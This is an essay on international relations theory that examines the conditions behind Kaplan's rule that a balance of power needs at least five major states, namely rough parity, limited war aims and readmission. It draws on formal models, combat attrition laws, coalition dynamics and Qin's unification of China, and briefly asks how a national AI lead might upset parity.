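# Rough parity, limited war aims and readmission: the conditions behind the five-actor rule, and what an AI advantage does to them

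## The five-actor rule and the three conditions it depends on

The balance of power is a condition among independent states in which none can dominate the rest, because states that feel threatened arm themselves or ally against any state that comes close. The phrase also refers to theories about how that condition arises and how long it lasts. Some of these theories hold that a system of independent powers needs at least five major members to sustain itself. Political scientists associate this five-actor rule with Morton Kaplan, who built it into a model of international politics in 1957.

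The five-actor rule holds only under three conditions. The first is rough parity, which means that powers may differ a good deal in strength so long as none is stronger than all the others combined. The second is limited war aims, which means that winners fight to change the terms between themselves and the loser but leave the loser in existence as an independent power. The third is readmission, which means that a beaten power later becomes an acceptable alliance partner again. If one of these conditions fails, five powers can become four, then three, and eventually one. Artificial intelligence (AI) most directly puts parity in doubt. If a lead in AI gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all the others even if they combined, the number of other powers might make no difference.

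### Kaplan's model

Kaplan set out his approach in a 1957 article, *Balance of Power, Bipolarity and other Models of International Systems*, and at greater length in a book published the same year, *System and Process in International Politics*. He worked from systems theory, which treats a group of states as a single system whose parts react to one another. The book describes six types of international system: the balance of power, a loose and a tight version of a world divided into two blocs, a world organisation strong enough to prevent war, a single world state, and a "unit veto" system in which any state, however weak, can destroy any other.

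In a review of the book, the economist Kenneth Boulding, in *Theoretical systems and political realities* (1958), described the membership of the balance-of-power type as a small group of national states, typically six or seven, of roughly equal size and strength. He matched it to the Western world of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Kaplan's floor was five. He called the members essential actors, meaning powers whose presence matters to the working of the system. (Later theorists gave the term a narrower, formal sense: a member that can turn some losing coalition into a winning one.) Six "essential rules" govern how these states behave. In paraphrase:

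1. Build up your capabilities, but negotiate for gains in preference to fighting for them.
2. Fight in preference to passing up a chance to increase your capabilities.
3. "Stop fighting rather than eliminate" an essential actor.
4. Oppose any state or coalition that moves toward "predominance" over the rest of the system.
5. Constrain any state that subscribes to "supranational organizing principles", that is, one that would put some authority or creed above the independence of states.
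6. Let a defeated or constrained essential actor back in as an "acceptable" partner, or bring up some lesser state to fill the gap, and treat every essential actor as a possible partner.

Under Kaplan's first two rules, states seek more capabilities and will go to war to get them. The other four rules restrain them, and the three conditions come partly from those four. Kaplan describes the members as roughly equal, which is the condition of rough parity, and rule 4 directs them to defend it against anyone who threatens it. Rule 3 limits war aims. Rule 6 provides for readmission, or for the others to find a substitute if the loser cannot return.

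Kaplan therefore stated all three conditions, and people who repeat "at least five" without the rules leave them out. In *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*, Kaplan (1961) wrote that a system of at least five essential actors "goes along with" the essential rules. He called this a regularity of his model and listed it with other regularities, such as 2 being the first integer greater than 1 and winter following fall. The number so applies to a system whose members already spare and readmit one another, and it gives no reason to expect five states with other habits to last.

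Boulding pointed out that Kaplan does not explain how the rules come to be accepted, and two later critics, William Riker and Kenneth Waltz, doubted that self-interested states would follow them at all. Boulding also noticed that Kaplan does not explain how a state becomes essential. Poland in the eighteenth century, he remarked, "clearly did not make the club". Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned Poland out of existence between 1772 and 1795. If Poland was an essential actor, members of the best-known balance-of-power system broke rule 3. But without a test for membership that is independent of who survived, a defender of the model can always say that Poland was not essential and the rule was not broken.

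### Why five

Two of Kaplan's claims bear on the choice of number. The first, from his 1961 statement, is that the survival of the essential actors and the limits on their aims depend on shifting, short-term alliances that states enter and leave as their interests change. The model does not predict which states will ally, but it does predict that if something outside the system keeps interfering with these shifts (a feud that prevents two powers from allying would be an example), other features of the system will change, including the number of members. The second is that there are so few major states (in the nineteenth century one could count them on one's fingers) that the disappearance of a single important one may unsettle the whole system. Kaplan contrasted this with an economy, where a change in one market often affects only that market.

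Together, these give a case for having some members to spare. Among five powers of equal strength, any three outweigh the other two. There are ten possible groups of three, and each power belongs to six of them. If A, B and C line up against D and E, the weaker side needs only one defector to become the stronger, and any of the three will do. C, for example, can join D and E if it starts to fear A and B. Three equal powers can form only three pairs, and each power belongs to two of them. If A and B destroy C, neither has a possible ally left against the other.

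If a five-power system loses one member for some years through defeat, occupation or revolution, a state that bids for mastery still faces three opponents. A three-power system that loses a member has only two left, and whichever of them grows faster then has no counterweight. The spare members of a five-power system preserve the balance while the missing power recovers and returns, so the argument for five already depends on readmission. If defeated powers never return, the system runs out of spare members after the first or second war.

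By this reckoning four would do nearly as well. Arthur Lee Burns, a theorist at the Australian National University, gave a reason for preferring five. *From Balance to Deterrence* (Burns 1957) favoured a world of five powers, or some larger odd number, all of similar strength, because an even number of equals can split into two equal alliances. Four can divide two against two, and six three against three, leaving no power outside to tip the balance. Three is also an odd number, so ruling it out depends on the argument from temporary loss.

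Burns acknowledged in a note that requiring an odd number of powers makes sense only if they are also required to be equally strong. He kept both requirements because together they gave a comparatively simple model. Without equality, an odd number of powers can still split into two evenly matched camps. Five powers with strengths of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15, for example, can divide into 30 and 20 against 20, 15 and 15, which puts 50 on each side. Burns added that even a very lopsided distribution may come close to such a division if a larger but looser alliance faces a smaller but tighter one. He also thought a world of unequal powers might correct itself more easily, because such powers have openings that equals lack for putting pressure on a divided world and breaking up the two camps.

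Boulding made a more basic objection, that Kaplan nowhere discusses what determines the size of a state, which Boulding thought should have been the cornerstone of the whole theory. He compared states to firms. If firms run into problems of internal communication early in their growth, many small ones survive and the market is competitive. If better communication removes that limit, the bigger firms absorb the smaller until only a few remain, or one. Similarly, there would be a balance among several smallish powers when the drawbacks of size set in early, and the number of powers would fall as technology pushed the limit outward. On this view, the number of great powers depends largely on how far a state can extend its organisation and its weapons. Having five would then be more a symptom of conditions that favour balance than a cause of it, and a change in technology could reduce that number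 whatever rules the members followed.

### How firm the number is

Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is one of the most influential books in the field, called Kaplan's minimum arbitrary. In his theory, states balance wherever they want to survive and no government stands above them, so two states are enough. He agreed that three is a bad number, since two can easily gang up on the third and divide the spoils. He put the lowest acceptable number for a system with more than two powers at four. Five had some appeal as the smallest number that leaves room for a balancer, a state that stays uncommitted and joins the weaker side when needed, but Waltz was sceptical of that argument too.

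Kaplan admitted that he could not answer such a charge with a proof. He had reached the model's conclusion informally, or "heuristically", as he put it. To prove it, he would have had to show that balancing was each state's best strategy, so that rational players would settle on it. He wrote in 1961 that "no game model yet exists" from which one could derive that conclusion. The problem had proved too complex to program on a computer, which would have had to work through every strategy and counterstrategy for every possible division of the spoils.

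His substitute was a competitive game of international politics, played by people. Kaplan, Burns and Richard Quandt presented it in *Theoretical Analysis of the "Balance of Power"* (1960) as a device for playing out models, "not as itself a model". They hoped that players would discard the hopeless strategies by instinct and that repeated play would eliminate the rest. The experimenters could vary the number of players, their rates of economic growth and their military strength, tell some of them to use deceit, and raise or lower the rewards for trying to dominate. This is about the right experiment for the five-actor rule, but a year later nobody had run it systematically.

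Kaplan also listed ways the theory might turn out to be wrong or empty. There might be no best strategy. States might balance out of cultural habit rather than strategic logic. Or the game's true solution might allow some player, at some stage, to seize dominance through a momentary advantage that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. In that last case, he observed, the system would still carry on as long as the player with the advantage did not know it had one. So a system can look self-sustaining for a long time because no one has recognised, or dared to use, the chance to end it.

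History offers limited evidence for the five-actor rule. The obvious case is Europe after 1815, when Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia were the great powers, but that is one system in which many things changed at once. Kaplan proposed comparing it with the Greek and Italian city-states to find out why some systems hold and others "roll up" into fewer and fewer hands. He acknowledged that the results would be hard to score. National capability is vaguer than national product, and nobody has said exactly when a war aim counts as limited. Kaplan warned that with so much room for judgement, an analyst could fudge the theory to fit almost any set of facts. A quarter of a century later, Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, found that earlier attempts to formalise the balance of power had met with little success and had left much of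 the scholarly intuition about it without theoretical justification.

### Survival and peace

Part of the confusion comes from the word "stable", which writers on the balance of power use in two senses. In the five-actor rule, stability means that all major powers survive as independent actors, whether or not they fight. *The Balance of Power* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989) defines it in nearly these terms: a system is stable when no state faces the possibility of losing its sovereignty. The book distinguishes this from resource stability, a stricter condition under which the distribution of wealth and power can shift only through differences in economic growth. A system could meet the first standard and fail the second if provinces changed hands after every war but every state survived.

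A system can be stable, in the sense that its great powers survive, without being peaceful. Deutsch and Singer (1964) examined the widely accepted belief that war becomes less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two poles toward many. They reasoned that with more powers, an enemy on one issue is an ally on another, so hatreds have less chance to harden, and each state has less attention to spare for any single rival. Their argument concerns the amount of fighting rather than the survival of the powers. In the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763, the five powers that would dominate Europe after 1815 all fought, with heavy losses, and all survived. This is evidence against the idea that having many powers brings peace, but it supports the five-actor rule. A system could also be peaceful but unstable if one great power absorbed another by threat alone.

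R. Harrison Wagner, a political scientist at the University of Texas, kept the two questions separate and reached a different answer from Kaplan's on the number of actors. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) modelled international politics as a noncooperative game, in which no outside authority can hold the players to their agreements. In one version, total resources are fixed, so whatever one state gains the others lose. He found that even under this harsh condition, systems can be stable with any number of actors from two through five, and that there is a well-defined sense in which the most stable system has three.

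Three powers, the number Waltz thought worst for a system of several powers, is the most stable number on Wagner's measure, and systems smaller than Kaplan's minimum of five can be stable. This result holds for a particular game with particular rules of attack, and it shows only that stability is possible. A system of five may still collapse if its members start from the wrong distribution of power. But the result does show that three or four powers are not too few as a matter of logic. In Wagner's game, conflict of interest among states promotes stability, partly because attackers cannot trust one another with the spoils of a victim, and a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce it. Rivalry among the winners thus gives the loser some of the protection that Kaplan needed a rule to provide.

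His findings on the distribution of power fit the picture of five equals less well. For each type of system he examined, at least one distribution produces peace as well as survival, and the more stable of these peaceful distributions are unequal. An unequal distribution can still satisfy rough parity, which excludes only a power stronger than all the others combined.

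## Rough parity: when the others together outweigh the strongest

Rough parity requires the strongest major state to have less than half of the major states' combined power. This condition assumes that allies' strengths add up, which in a real war they often do not.

*System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) begins with a definition from Quincy Wright's *A Study of War* (1942), which describes the balance of power as a system for keeping every state convinced that if it attacked, it would meet "an invincible combination of the others". Once one state holds more than half of all power, the others cannot form such a combination.

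How big a lead can the others tolerate? Suppose that n − 1 states have one unit of power each and that one further state has r units. The share of that stronger state is

r / (r + n − 1),

which reaches one half when r = n − 1. Among five states, then, the leader has to be four times as strong as each of its rivals before it matches them all. Among three, twice as strong is enough. A state with double the power of each rival has half of the total in a three-power system but only a third of it in a five-power system, so adding members raises the lead that the others can withstand.

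A similar sum applies to conquest. If one of n equal powers swallows another whole, it ends up with 2/n of the total.

| Number of powers | Lead over each equal rival at which one power matches all the rest | Share of a power that absorbs one of its equals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 times | 67% |
| 4 | 3 times | 50% |
| 5 | 4 times | 40% |
| 6 | 5 times | 33% |
| 7 | 6 times | 29% |

Five is the smallest number of equal powers at which one can completely conquer another and still be weaker than the survivors combined. This is arguably a better reason for five than Burns's preference for odd numbers, because it does not depend on how the alliances divide, though it also assumes that the powers start out equal. If the same state absorbs a second victim, it has 60% of the total power, and the others together no longer outweigh it.

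### Which powers count

When rivals are unequal, only their combined strength matters to the leader's share, and counting them can be very misleading. For example, five states might have shares of 35, 30, 25, 5 and 5. Any two of the three large states have a majority (65, 60 or 55), but even the strongest reaches only 45 with both small states on its side. The small states therefore cannot change which side is stronger, and the system works as if it had only three states.

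Niou and Ordeshook in 1986, and the two of them with Rose in 1989, used the formal test of an essential actor, which asks whether a state can turn some losing coalition into a winning one. In the example the three large states pass and the two small ones fail. The test supplies the definition that Boulding found lacking in Kaplan, and it does not require anyone to know in advance which states survived. (Applying it to eighteenth-century Poland would still take a set of power shares for 1772, and those would be guesswork.)

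A state's size is a poor guide to whether it is essential. With shares of 49, 49 and 2, neither large state has a majority alone, but either can get one by adding the third, so the state with 2 is as essential as the others. With shares of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15, all five states are essential. Even a state with 15 can join the two with 20 and raise their total from 40 to 55. To judge how secure it is, a state should therefore look at the whole distribution, because a shift of power between two other states can make it essential or inessential while its own strength stays the same.

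The test bears on survival because a threatened state usually needs help, and others have more reason to help a state whose weight can decide the outcome. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, leaders want more resources but put their own country's survival first, and they think through the consequences of a war or an alliance before entering it. Suppose the state with 35 absorbs both of the small ones. It then has 45, and the other two large states still outweigh it with 55. They may dislike the change, but if they look ahead they can see that neither is in immediate danger, so they have little reason to go to war over it. Five states have become three, even though the largest share never reached one half.

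Niou and Ordeshook gave necessary and sufficient conditions both for the survival of every state and for the stricter condition of resource stability, in which no power can change hands. In a later chapter with Rose, they extended the analysis to systems with any number of countries and found that both are possible. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, explained that resource stability guarantees survival, because no state can lose everything if none can lose anything, but that survival does not guarantee resource stability. Sweden, for example, was a great power in 1648 and had lost that rank by 1721, but it remained independent.

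### A leader with exactly half

The borderline case, in which one state has exactly half of all power, is unusually stable, at least in theory. Suppose A has 40 units of power, B has 35 and C has 25, and A and B set out to destroy C. If they succeed, one of them will be strong enough to destroy the other, unless they divide C so that each finishes with exactly 50.

C can exploit this by handing 10 units to one attacker, A, to head off the attack. A then has 50, B still has 35 and C has 15, and this division is stable. A is secure because B and C together can only match it. But A cannot easily expand, because any gain would give it more than half the total and allow it to defeat the other two combined. If A attacks either B or C, the other therefore has to help, and together they can hold A to a draw. B also has good reason not to attack C, since A might join in, and even a small share of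 C's units would give A a majority and make B the next victim.

Robert Powell and Emerson Niou separately pointed out this kind of settlement to Wagner, whose own game had the victim losing more. Wagner replied that the bargain holds only if C can complete the transfer before B is able to respond. If B hears of the offer in time, B can make a counter-offer, and then B and C will both prefer to join against A.

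In practice, nobody can measure power precisely enough to stop a transfer at exactly one half. The arrangement would also fail without any aggression if A's economy grew slightly faster than the others, which is one way a lead in AI could upset parity. Still, the example helps show why rough parity is not the same as equality. Among three equal powers, any two can overwhelm the third, and the distribution of power gives no indication of which will be the victim. With shares of 50, 35 and 15, the strongest state cannot lose to the other two, and each of those two depends on the other's survival.

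Wagner's finding that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal is consistent with this. He also distinguished bipolar from multipolar stable distributions and found that each type has some of the properties earlier writers claimed for it. Neither type requires the matched great powers that Kaplan described. If Wagner is right, levelling the great powers could make a system less secure even if it moved every state further from half the total.

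### Parity among permanent enemies

The reasoning so far assumes that states can change sides, and parity protects them much less if they cannot. In *Countries' Survival in Networked International Environments*, Li, Morse and colleagues (2017) studied a game in which each pair of countries has a fixed relation: friends, adversaries, or neither. Each country divides its power among attacking adversaries, helping friends and keeping a reserve. A country's support is the sum of its reserve, the help its friends send and the power it directs at its adversaries. The country is safe if its support is greater than the power its adversaries direct at it, precarious if the two are equal and unsafe if its support is smaller. Safe and precarious countries both count as survivors.

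Every country puts its own survival first, and after that it wants its friends to survive and its adversaries not to. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no country can gain by changing only its own.

Li and colleagues gave an example with three mutual adversaries, A with a power of 8, B with 6 and C with 4. This meets the condition of rough parity, since A has 44% of the total. Yet each of the three is the only survivor in some equilibrium. *The Power Allocation Game on A Network* (Li and Morse, 2018) gives allocations that produce all three outcomes, and a fourth equilibrium in which every country is precarious. The table shows how much power the other two countries direct at each target.

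| Equilibrium | Against A (power 8) | Against B (power 6) | Against C (power 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A survives | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Only B survives | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Only C survives | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| All three precarious | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The weakest country can be the sole survivor because the other two direct most of their power at each other. A directs 6 units at B and 2 at C, while B directs all 6 of its units at A. C then adds 3 units against A and 1 against B, which is enough to make both unsafe. Neither A nor B can save itself by changing course alone, because a country without friends already counts all of its own power as support, wherever it directs that power, and cannot reduce the attacks on it.

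Li and Morse compared this to a third party profiting from a quarrel, and cited Catherine the Great of Russia. In November 1791 she told her secretary that she was racking her brains to push the courts of Vienna and Berlin into the affairs of revolutionary France, "to have my hands free". Russia and Prussia carried out the second partition of Poland just over a year later.

In the fourth equilibrium, each pair of countries directs equal force at each other, and every country uses all its power. With three countries, the force each member of a pair directs at the other is half the difference between the pair's combined power and the third country's power. A and B direct (8 + 6 − 4)/2 = 5 at each other, A and C direct 3, and B and C direct 1. If A had 11 instead of 8, B and C would have to direct (6 + 4 − 11)/2 = −0.5 at each other, which is impossible. Li and Morse proved that for any number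 of countries that are all mutual adversaries, a standoff of this kind exists if and only if none of them is stronger than all the others combined.

A later version of the game allows more ruthless choices. In Zhang, Li and Mei (2025), in *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks*, a country may sacrifice one friend if it gains more elsewhere by doing so. For a world of three or more countries in which everyone is everyone else's enemy, the three researchers proved the following:

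- The countries can never all be safe at once, whatever the distribution of power.
- If one country is stronger than all the others combined, it is the only safe country in every equilibrium.
- If no country is that strong, there is always an equilibrium in which none is safe.

If a dominant country A has 11 units of strength, B has 6 and C has 4, then B and C together can direct at most 10 at A, so A is safe whatever they do. A can also direct 6 at B and 4 at C, which uses up their entire strength and leaves A with one unit to spare.

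Neither B nor C has to be destroyed in that case. A's attacks may leave them precarious, which counts as surviving in the earlier terminology of Li and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also proved that every game of their type, including those with a dominant country, has at least one equilibrium in which no country is in danger. Under parity, by contrast, an equilibrium may have a single survivor. The one-half line therefore marks the point at which the strongest country becomes secure regardless of what the others do. It does not separate worlds in which everyone survives from worlds in which only the strongest does. Above it, the others' survival depends on what the strongest wants.

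These games are a harsh test of parity because they fix in advance who is hostile to whom. In the example of 8, 6 and 4, B and C would do well to stop fighting each other and join against A, as Kaplan's essential actors are supposed to do. Li and colleagues proved that if a group of mutual friends has at least as much power as all its adversaries, every member of the group survives in every equilibrium. If B and C became friends, their combined 10 would exceed A's 8, so both would be certain to survive, while A would have no such guarantee. The lone-survivor results are therefore mainly evidence about states that cannot realign, and Kaplan's system depends on the freedom to realign. Li and colleagues left open whether countries in a game with several equilibria can reach one in which they survive.

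Zhang and colleagues also compared their model with historical data, using the Composite Index of National Capability, a standard measure of state power, and the Correlates of War project's records of past wars. They derived a measure of how likely each country is to survive from the game, calibrated it on data from the Second World War, and found that it predicted which countries were safe with a yearly accuracy above 70%. This is modest support for the one-half condition, because the data come from one war, in which the camps were unusually clear, and the test concerns the whole model rather than that condition by itself.

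Van Belle built a simulation of realist international politics, in which states look after themselves with no authority above them, for seven human players. He ran it over the internet so that he could complete a very large number of runs in a short time. He drew five hypotheses from four existing propositions about power, the number of actors and survival, and tested them by comparing how power was distributed with how many players were left at the end. He found some clear statistical results when he examined pairs of variables. When he analysed several variables together, he reported "a modest surprise", which he used to suggest directions for later theory and testing.

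Van Belle presented the simulation as a step between formal theory and the complexity of the real world. Its players could misjudge one another, which players in the formal games generally don't do. But the combined analysis differed from what he had expected, so it would be rash to use a table of shares alone to predict who survives.

### Does parity cause war?

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who founded power transition theory, argued in *World Politics* (1958) that war between great powers is most likely when they are close to equal, and above all when a rising state is overtaking the dominant one. He thought believers in the balance of power had this backwards. When two states are level, each may believe it can win, but when one is clearly stronger, the weaker dare not attack and the stronger can usually get its way without fighting.

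Some evidence supports him. Organski's theory originally applied only to the period after the industrial revolution, when states could overtake one another through rapid economic growth. In *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, Kim (1992) revised it to cover 1648 to 1815 and found that rough equality between rival sides made great-power war more likely then too.

Other studies disagree about whether parity makes war less likely. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, noted that Siverson and Tennefoss had found an even distribution of power more peaceful, while Kim and Moul had found the opposite. In his own model, the risk of war depends instead on the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits, such as territory. Two equal states that divide the benefits equally have little to gain from fighting. If one of them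 has most of the territory, the other has a reason to demand more and the strength to back up the demand. Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, observed that scholars had defended every possible relation between the distribution of power and the likelihood of war, and argued that each claim follows from some plausible set of premises.

Even if Organski is right, his objection does not count directly against rough parity, because it concerns equality between two rivals or two rival sides. Rough parity compares the strongest state with all the others together. A system with power shares of 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15 percent satisfies both Organski and Kaplan. No rival comes near the leader, so no power transition is under way, and the other four can combine 60 percent against the leader if it tries to conquer them. The two ideas conflict only if Organski's preponderant state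 needs more than half of all power to keep the peace. The weaker states would then have to accept an order in which they could no longer defend their independence.

Organski's claim also concerns peace, while the five-actor rule concerns survival. That distinction is sound, but the two are related, because every war between great powers gives the winners an opportunity to destroy a loser. If near-equality does lead to more wars, these opportunities will come more often, and the survival of the system will depend more on winners choosing not to take them.

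## Whether the weaker powers can combine in time and fight as one

A leader with 40% of all power is weaker than four rivals with 15% each only if the four fight together. If they fight it one at a time, it never faces more than 15%. How much the leader gains from fighting them separately depends on how much an advantage in strength affects who wins, how long the others take to ally, and how much of their strength they can bring to the same fight.

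### What division costs in battle

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two laws of how opposing forces wear each other down. His linear law applies when each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time, as in a line of swordsmen. Extra soldiers must wait their turn, so a force's strength is the number of soldiers multiplied by the effectiveness of each. The law also covers gunfire aimed at an area instead of at particular targets, because a larger force then gives the enemy more to hit.

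The square law describes soldiers with long-range weapons who can aim at any enemy in view. Let A and B be the sizes of two forces, and let a and b be the rate at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. Then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, so the side with the larger term has soldiers left when the other has none. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A machine-gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen can therefore replace only four of them, because the enemy directs at him all the fire it would have divided among the four.

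Suppose five powers have equal forces, but one has weapons q times as effective as the others'. Under the square law, the leader has a strength of q and the other four together have 4² = 16, so it can beat them united only if q exceeds 16. If it fights them one at a time, each battle takes 1² = 1 from its strength, so it can beat all four if q exceeds 4. Under the linear law, the four have a combined strength of 4 whether they fight together or in turn, so the threshold is 4 in both cases.

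With n powers, the square law gives a threshold of (n − 1)² against rivals who fight together and n − 1 against rivals who fight one at a time. Some military analysts use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise between the two laws, and the table includes it.

| Number of powers | United rivals, square law | United rivals, exponent 1.5 | United rivals, linear law | Rivals one at a time, any of these laws |
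|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 81 | 27 | 9 | 9 |

Under the square law, additional members therefore strengthen a united coalition far more than they help rivals who fight separately. Suppose q is 9 in the five-power example. If the four rivals fight together, they destroy the leader and keep about two-thirds of their forces. If they fight separately, the leader destroys all four and keeps about three-quarters of its own.

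Even a small delay sharply reduces the allies' combined strength. If three of four allies fight first and the last arrives after they have lost, their total strength is 3² + 1² = 10 instead of 4² = 16. If they arrive in two pairs, it is 2² + 2² = 8, which is no longer enough to stop a leader with a q of 9. Distance has a similar effect, because the farther a state has to send its forces, the less of its strength it can use. Four allies who can each get 70% of their troops to the battlefield have a combined strength of 2.8², or about 7.8, less than half of their full strength.

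The square law also shows how a leader can overturn a system that meets the condition of rough parity. Suppose the leader has no better weapons than its four rivals but is slightly more than twice as large as each of them. It holds only about a third of all power, and the four united would easily defeat it. But if each rival's strength is 1, the leader's is slightly over 2² = 4. Fighting the rivals separately reduces its strength by 1 each time, so it can defeat all four in turn.

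These thresholds assume that nobody can replace losses between battles. A leader that recovers fully after each victory needs only a slight advantage to beat its rivals one at a time, under either law. But a pause may also give the remaining rivals time to rearm or form an alliance. The laws also describe attrition within a single battle, while in a war much of each army may be elsewhere, and the ratio of forces has in practice been a poor guide to who wins. The exact thresholds therefore matter less than the large gap between the strength a leader needs to beat its rivals together and the strength it needs to beat them separately. That gap nearly disappears if the linear law is closer to the truth.

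### When fighting settles more

Economists who study conflict usually allow for luck. They often use a contest function, which gives the chance that a side putting in effort x defeats a side putting in effort y:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m, or combat decisiveness, measures how strongly an advantage in forces raises the chance of winning. A side with twice its opponent's forces wins 67% of the time if m is 1, 80% if m is 2 and 94% if m is 4.

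The next table applies the formula to a leader with 2 units of power and four rivals with 1 unit each. To dominate the system, the leader has to win one war against all four or four wars in a row. The last column assumes that the leader adds each victim's power to its own.

| Decisiveness (m) | One war against all four | Four separate wars, no gains | Four separate wars, absorbing each loser |
|---|---|---|---|
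| 1 | 33% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 41% | 65% |
| 4 | 6% | 78% | 92% |

When m is 1, the leader gains nothing by fighting its rivals one at a time, because it has to win four uncertain wars. At higher values of m, a united coalition is safer and a divided one is much more vulnerable. New weapons that raise m by making battles more decisive can therefore either protect the weaker powers or ruin them, depending on whether they act together.

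In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Hirshleifer (1995) examined how decisiveness affects a group of rivals over a longer period. He defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each contestant divides its efforts between using its resources productively and fighting to keep them or take more. Hirshleifer found that anarchy is sustainable only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly, meaning the decisiveness parameter is sufficiently low, and incomes exceed the minimum contestants need to remain viable. Otherwise the system may dissolve into a formless condition he called "amorphy", or into a more organised order such as a hierarchy.

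A simplified example, which leaves out the choices that Hirshleifer's contestants make, helps show why decisiveness matters. Suppose two states always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and each round of fighting divides all resources between them in the ratio x^m to y^m. One state starts with 20% more than the other. If m is one half, its lead shrinks to about 1% after four rounds. If m is 2, its lead grows to 44% after one round, and after four rounds it has eighteen times as much as its rival. The states drift back toward equality when m is low, but when m is high, the resources a state wins help it win more.

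The theory covers conflicts of many kinds. Hirshleifer (2009), in a reprint of *Anarchy and its breakdown*, gave as examples international struggles for control of the globe's resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and fights between male elephant seals. Under his result, the survival of independent rivals depends on how decisive fighting is and how much they have to live on. This is a problem for the five-actor rule, because adding rivals does not by itself make fighting less decisive or ensure that each rival has enough to live on.

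A newer model of competition within a society casts similar doubt on the protection that numbers give. In Papazyan (2026), lineages of players accumulate power, which raises their chance of winning later conflicts over resources. In large societies, power generically ends up with a few lineages if nothing checks political competition. Unlike lineages, states have territory and armies and are few enough to watch one another closely, so the result is at most a reason not to assume that a larger membership corrects a growing lead.

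### Why coalitions form late

A coalition against a dangerous state protects everyone that state threatens, including those who stay out. Each government would therefore like the others to do the fighting, because staying out saves its own troops and may leave it stronger than its neighbours if they wear themselves out. This free-rider problem can get worse as the number of powers grows.

The volunteer's dilemma, a standard game in which someone has to make a sacrifice for a benefit that all will share, illustrates the effect. Suppose a leader attacks one power while the others look on, and any single onlooker could stop the attack by entering the war. For each onlooker, the loss from entering is half the value of the rescue, and each must decide without knowing what the others will do. If every onlooker follows the same equilibrium strategy, the chance that nobody enters is (1/2)^(k/(k−1)),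 where k is the number of onlookers.

The chance that no onlooker enters is 25% in a four-power system, which has two onlookers. It rises to 35% with five powers and 45% with ten. Adding potential rescuers makes a rescue less likely because each has more reason to leave it to the others. The game also has equilibria in which one particular power always enters and the rest rely on it. A well-known balancer can therefore solve the problem if it is strong enough and the others correctly predict what it will do.

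Governments may also join the stronger side, which political scientists call bandwagoning. A weak state near the leader may expect to be overrun before help arrives, and a more ambitious one may want a share of the spoils. Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden sided with Napoleon against Austria in 1805 and gained territory. Italy declared war on France on 10 June 1940, when the French were already close to defeat. Bandwagoning is more tempting when decisiveness (m) is high. If one side has 60% of the power and the other 40%, the stronger wins 60% of the time when m is 1 but 84% of the time when m is 4. Each state that changes sides improves the leader's odds and gives the next state more reason to follow.

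Even a government willing to fight may misjudge the danger. It can count a rival's soldiers and ships, but it may not know how effective the rival's weapons or methods are until someone has fought against them. In the five-power illustration, the leader cannot beat the others even one after another if q is 3 but can beat them all if q is 5, and an observer could easily mistake one value for the other. In August 1939 Stalin made a pact with Germany, expecting a long war between Germany and the western powers. But France fell within six weeks of the German attack in May 1940, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union a year later.

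Prussia did nearly all of these things in little more than a year. It stayed neutral while Napoleon fought Austria and Russia in the autumn of 1805. It was preparing to intervene when he won at Austerlitz in December. It then made a treaty with him and accepted Hanover. In October 1806 Prussia went to war with France almost alone, and Napoleon routed its main armies in one day, at Jena and Auerstedt, before the Russians could reach them.

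### Qin and its six rivals

The clearest case of a leader defeating its rivals in turn comes from ancient China. By the Warring States period, which historians usually date from 475 to 221 BCE, seven major states remained of a much larger number: Qin, Han, Wei, Zhao, Chu, Yan and Qi. They made and broke alliances as freely as Kaplan's essential actors, and there were two more of them than the five his rule requires.

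Chinese strategists of the time distinguished "vertical" alliances, which joined states from north to south against Qin in the west, from "horizontal" ones, which joined individual states with Qin. Several vertical alliances fought Qin, one as early as 318 BCE. But their members had quarrels of their own and did not always agree on which state was the most dangerous. In 284 BCE, Qin joined Yan, Zhao, Han and Wei in attacking Qi, then Qin's strongest rival in the east. Qi recovered its territory but never regained its former power.

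Qin's policy was to keep on good terms with distant states while attacking nearby ones. It crushed Zhao at Changping in 260 BCE, when Zhao had little effective help. Some balancing continued. Armies from Wei and Chu relieved Zhao's besieged capital three years later, and another coalition marched against Qin in 241 BCE, but neither effort led to a lasting alliance. Qin then destroyed its rivals within a decade.

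| State | Date of conquest |
|---|---|
| Han | 230 BCE |
| Zhao | 228 BCE (a remnant held out until 222) |
| Wei | 225 BCE |
| Chu | 223 BCE |
| Yan | 222 BCE |
| Qi | 221 BCE |

Qi, at the opposite end of the system from Qin, stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered the other five states. Ancient accounts attribute this to Qin's bribes to Qi's chief minister. By the time Qin's army reached Qi, no other state was left to help defend it.

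Nobody can calculate the seven states' shares of power accurately enough to say when Qin came to hold more than half. It may have done so before 230 BCE, in which case its final conquests show what happens once rough parity has gone. But Qin took several generations to reach that position, and having seven members did not save the system even while a determined coalition could still have checked Qin.

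### How often one power ends up dominant

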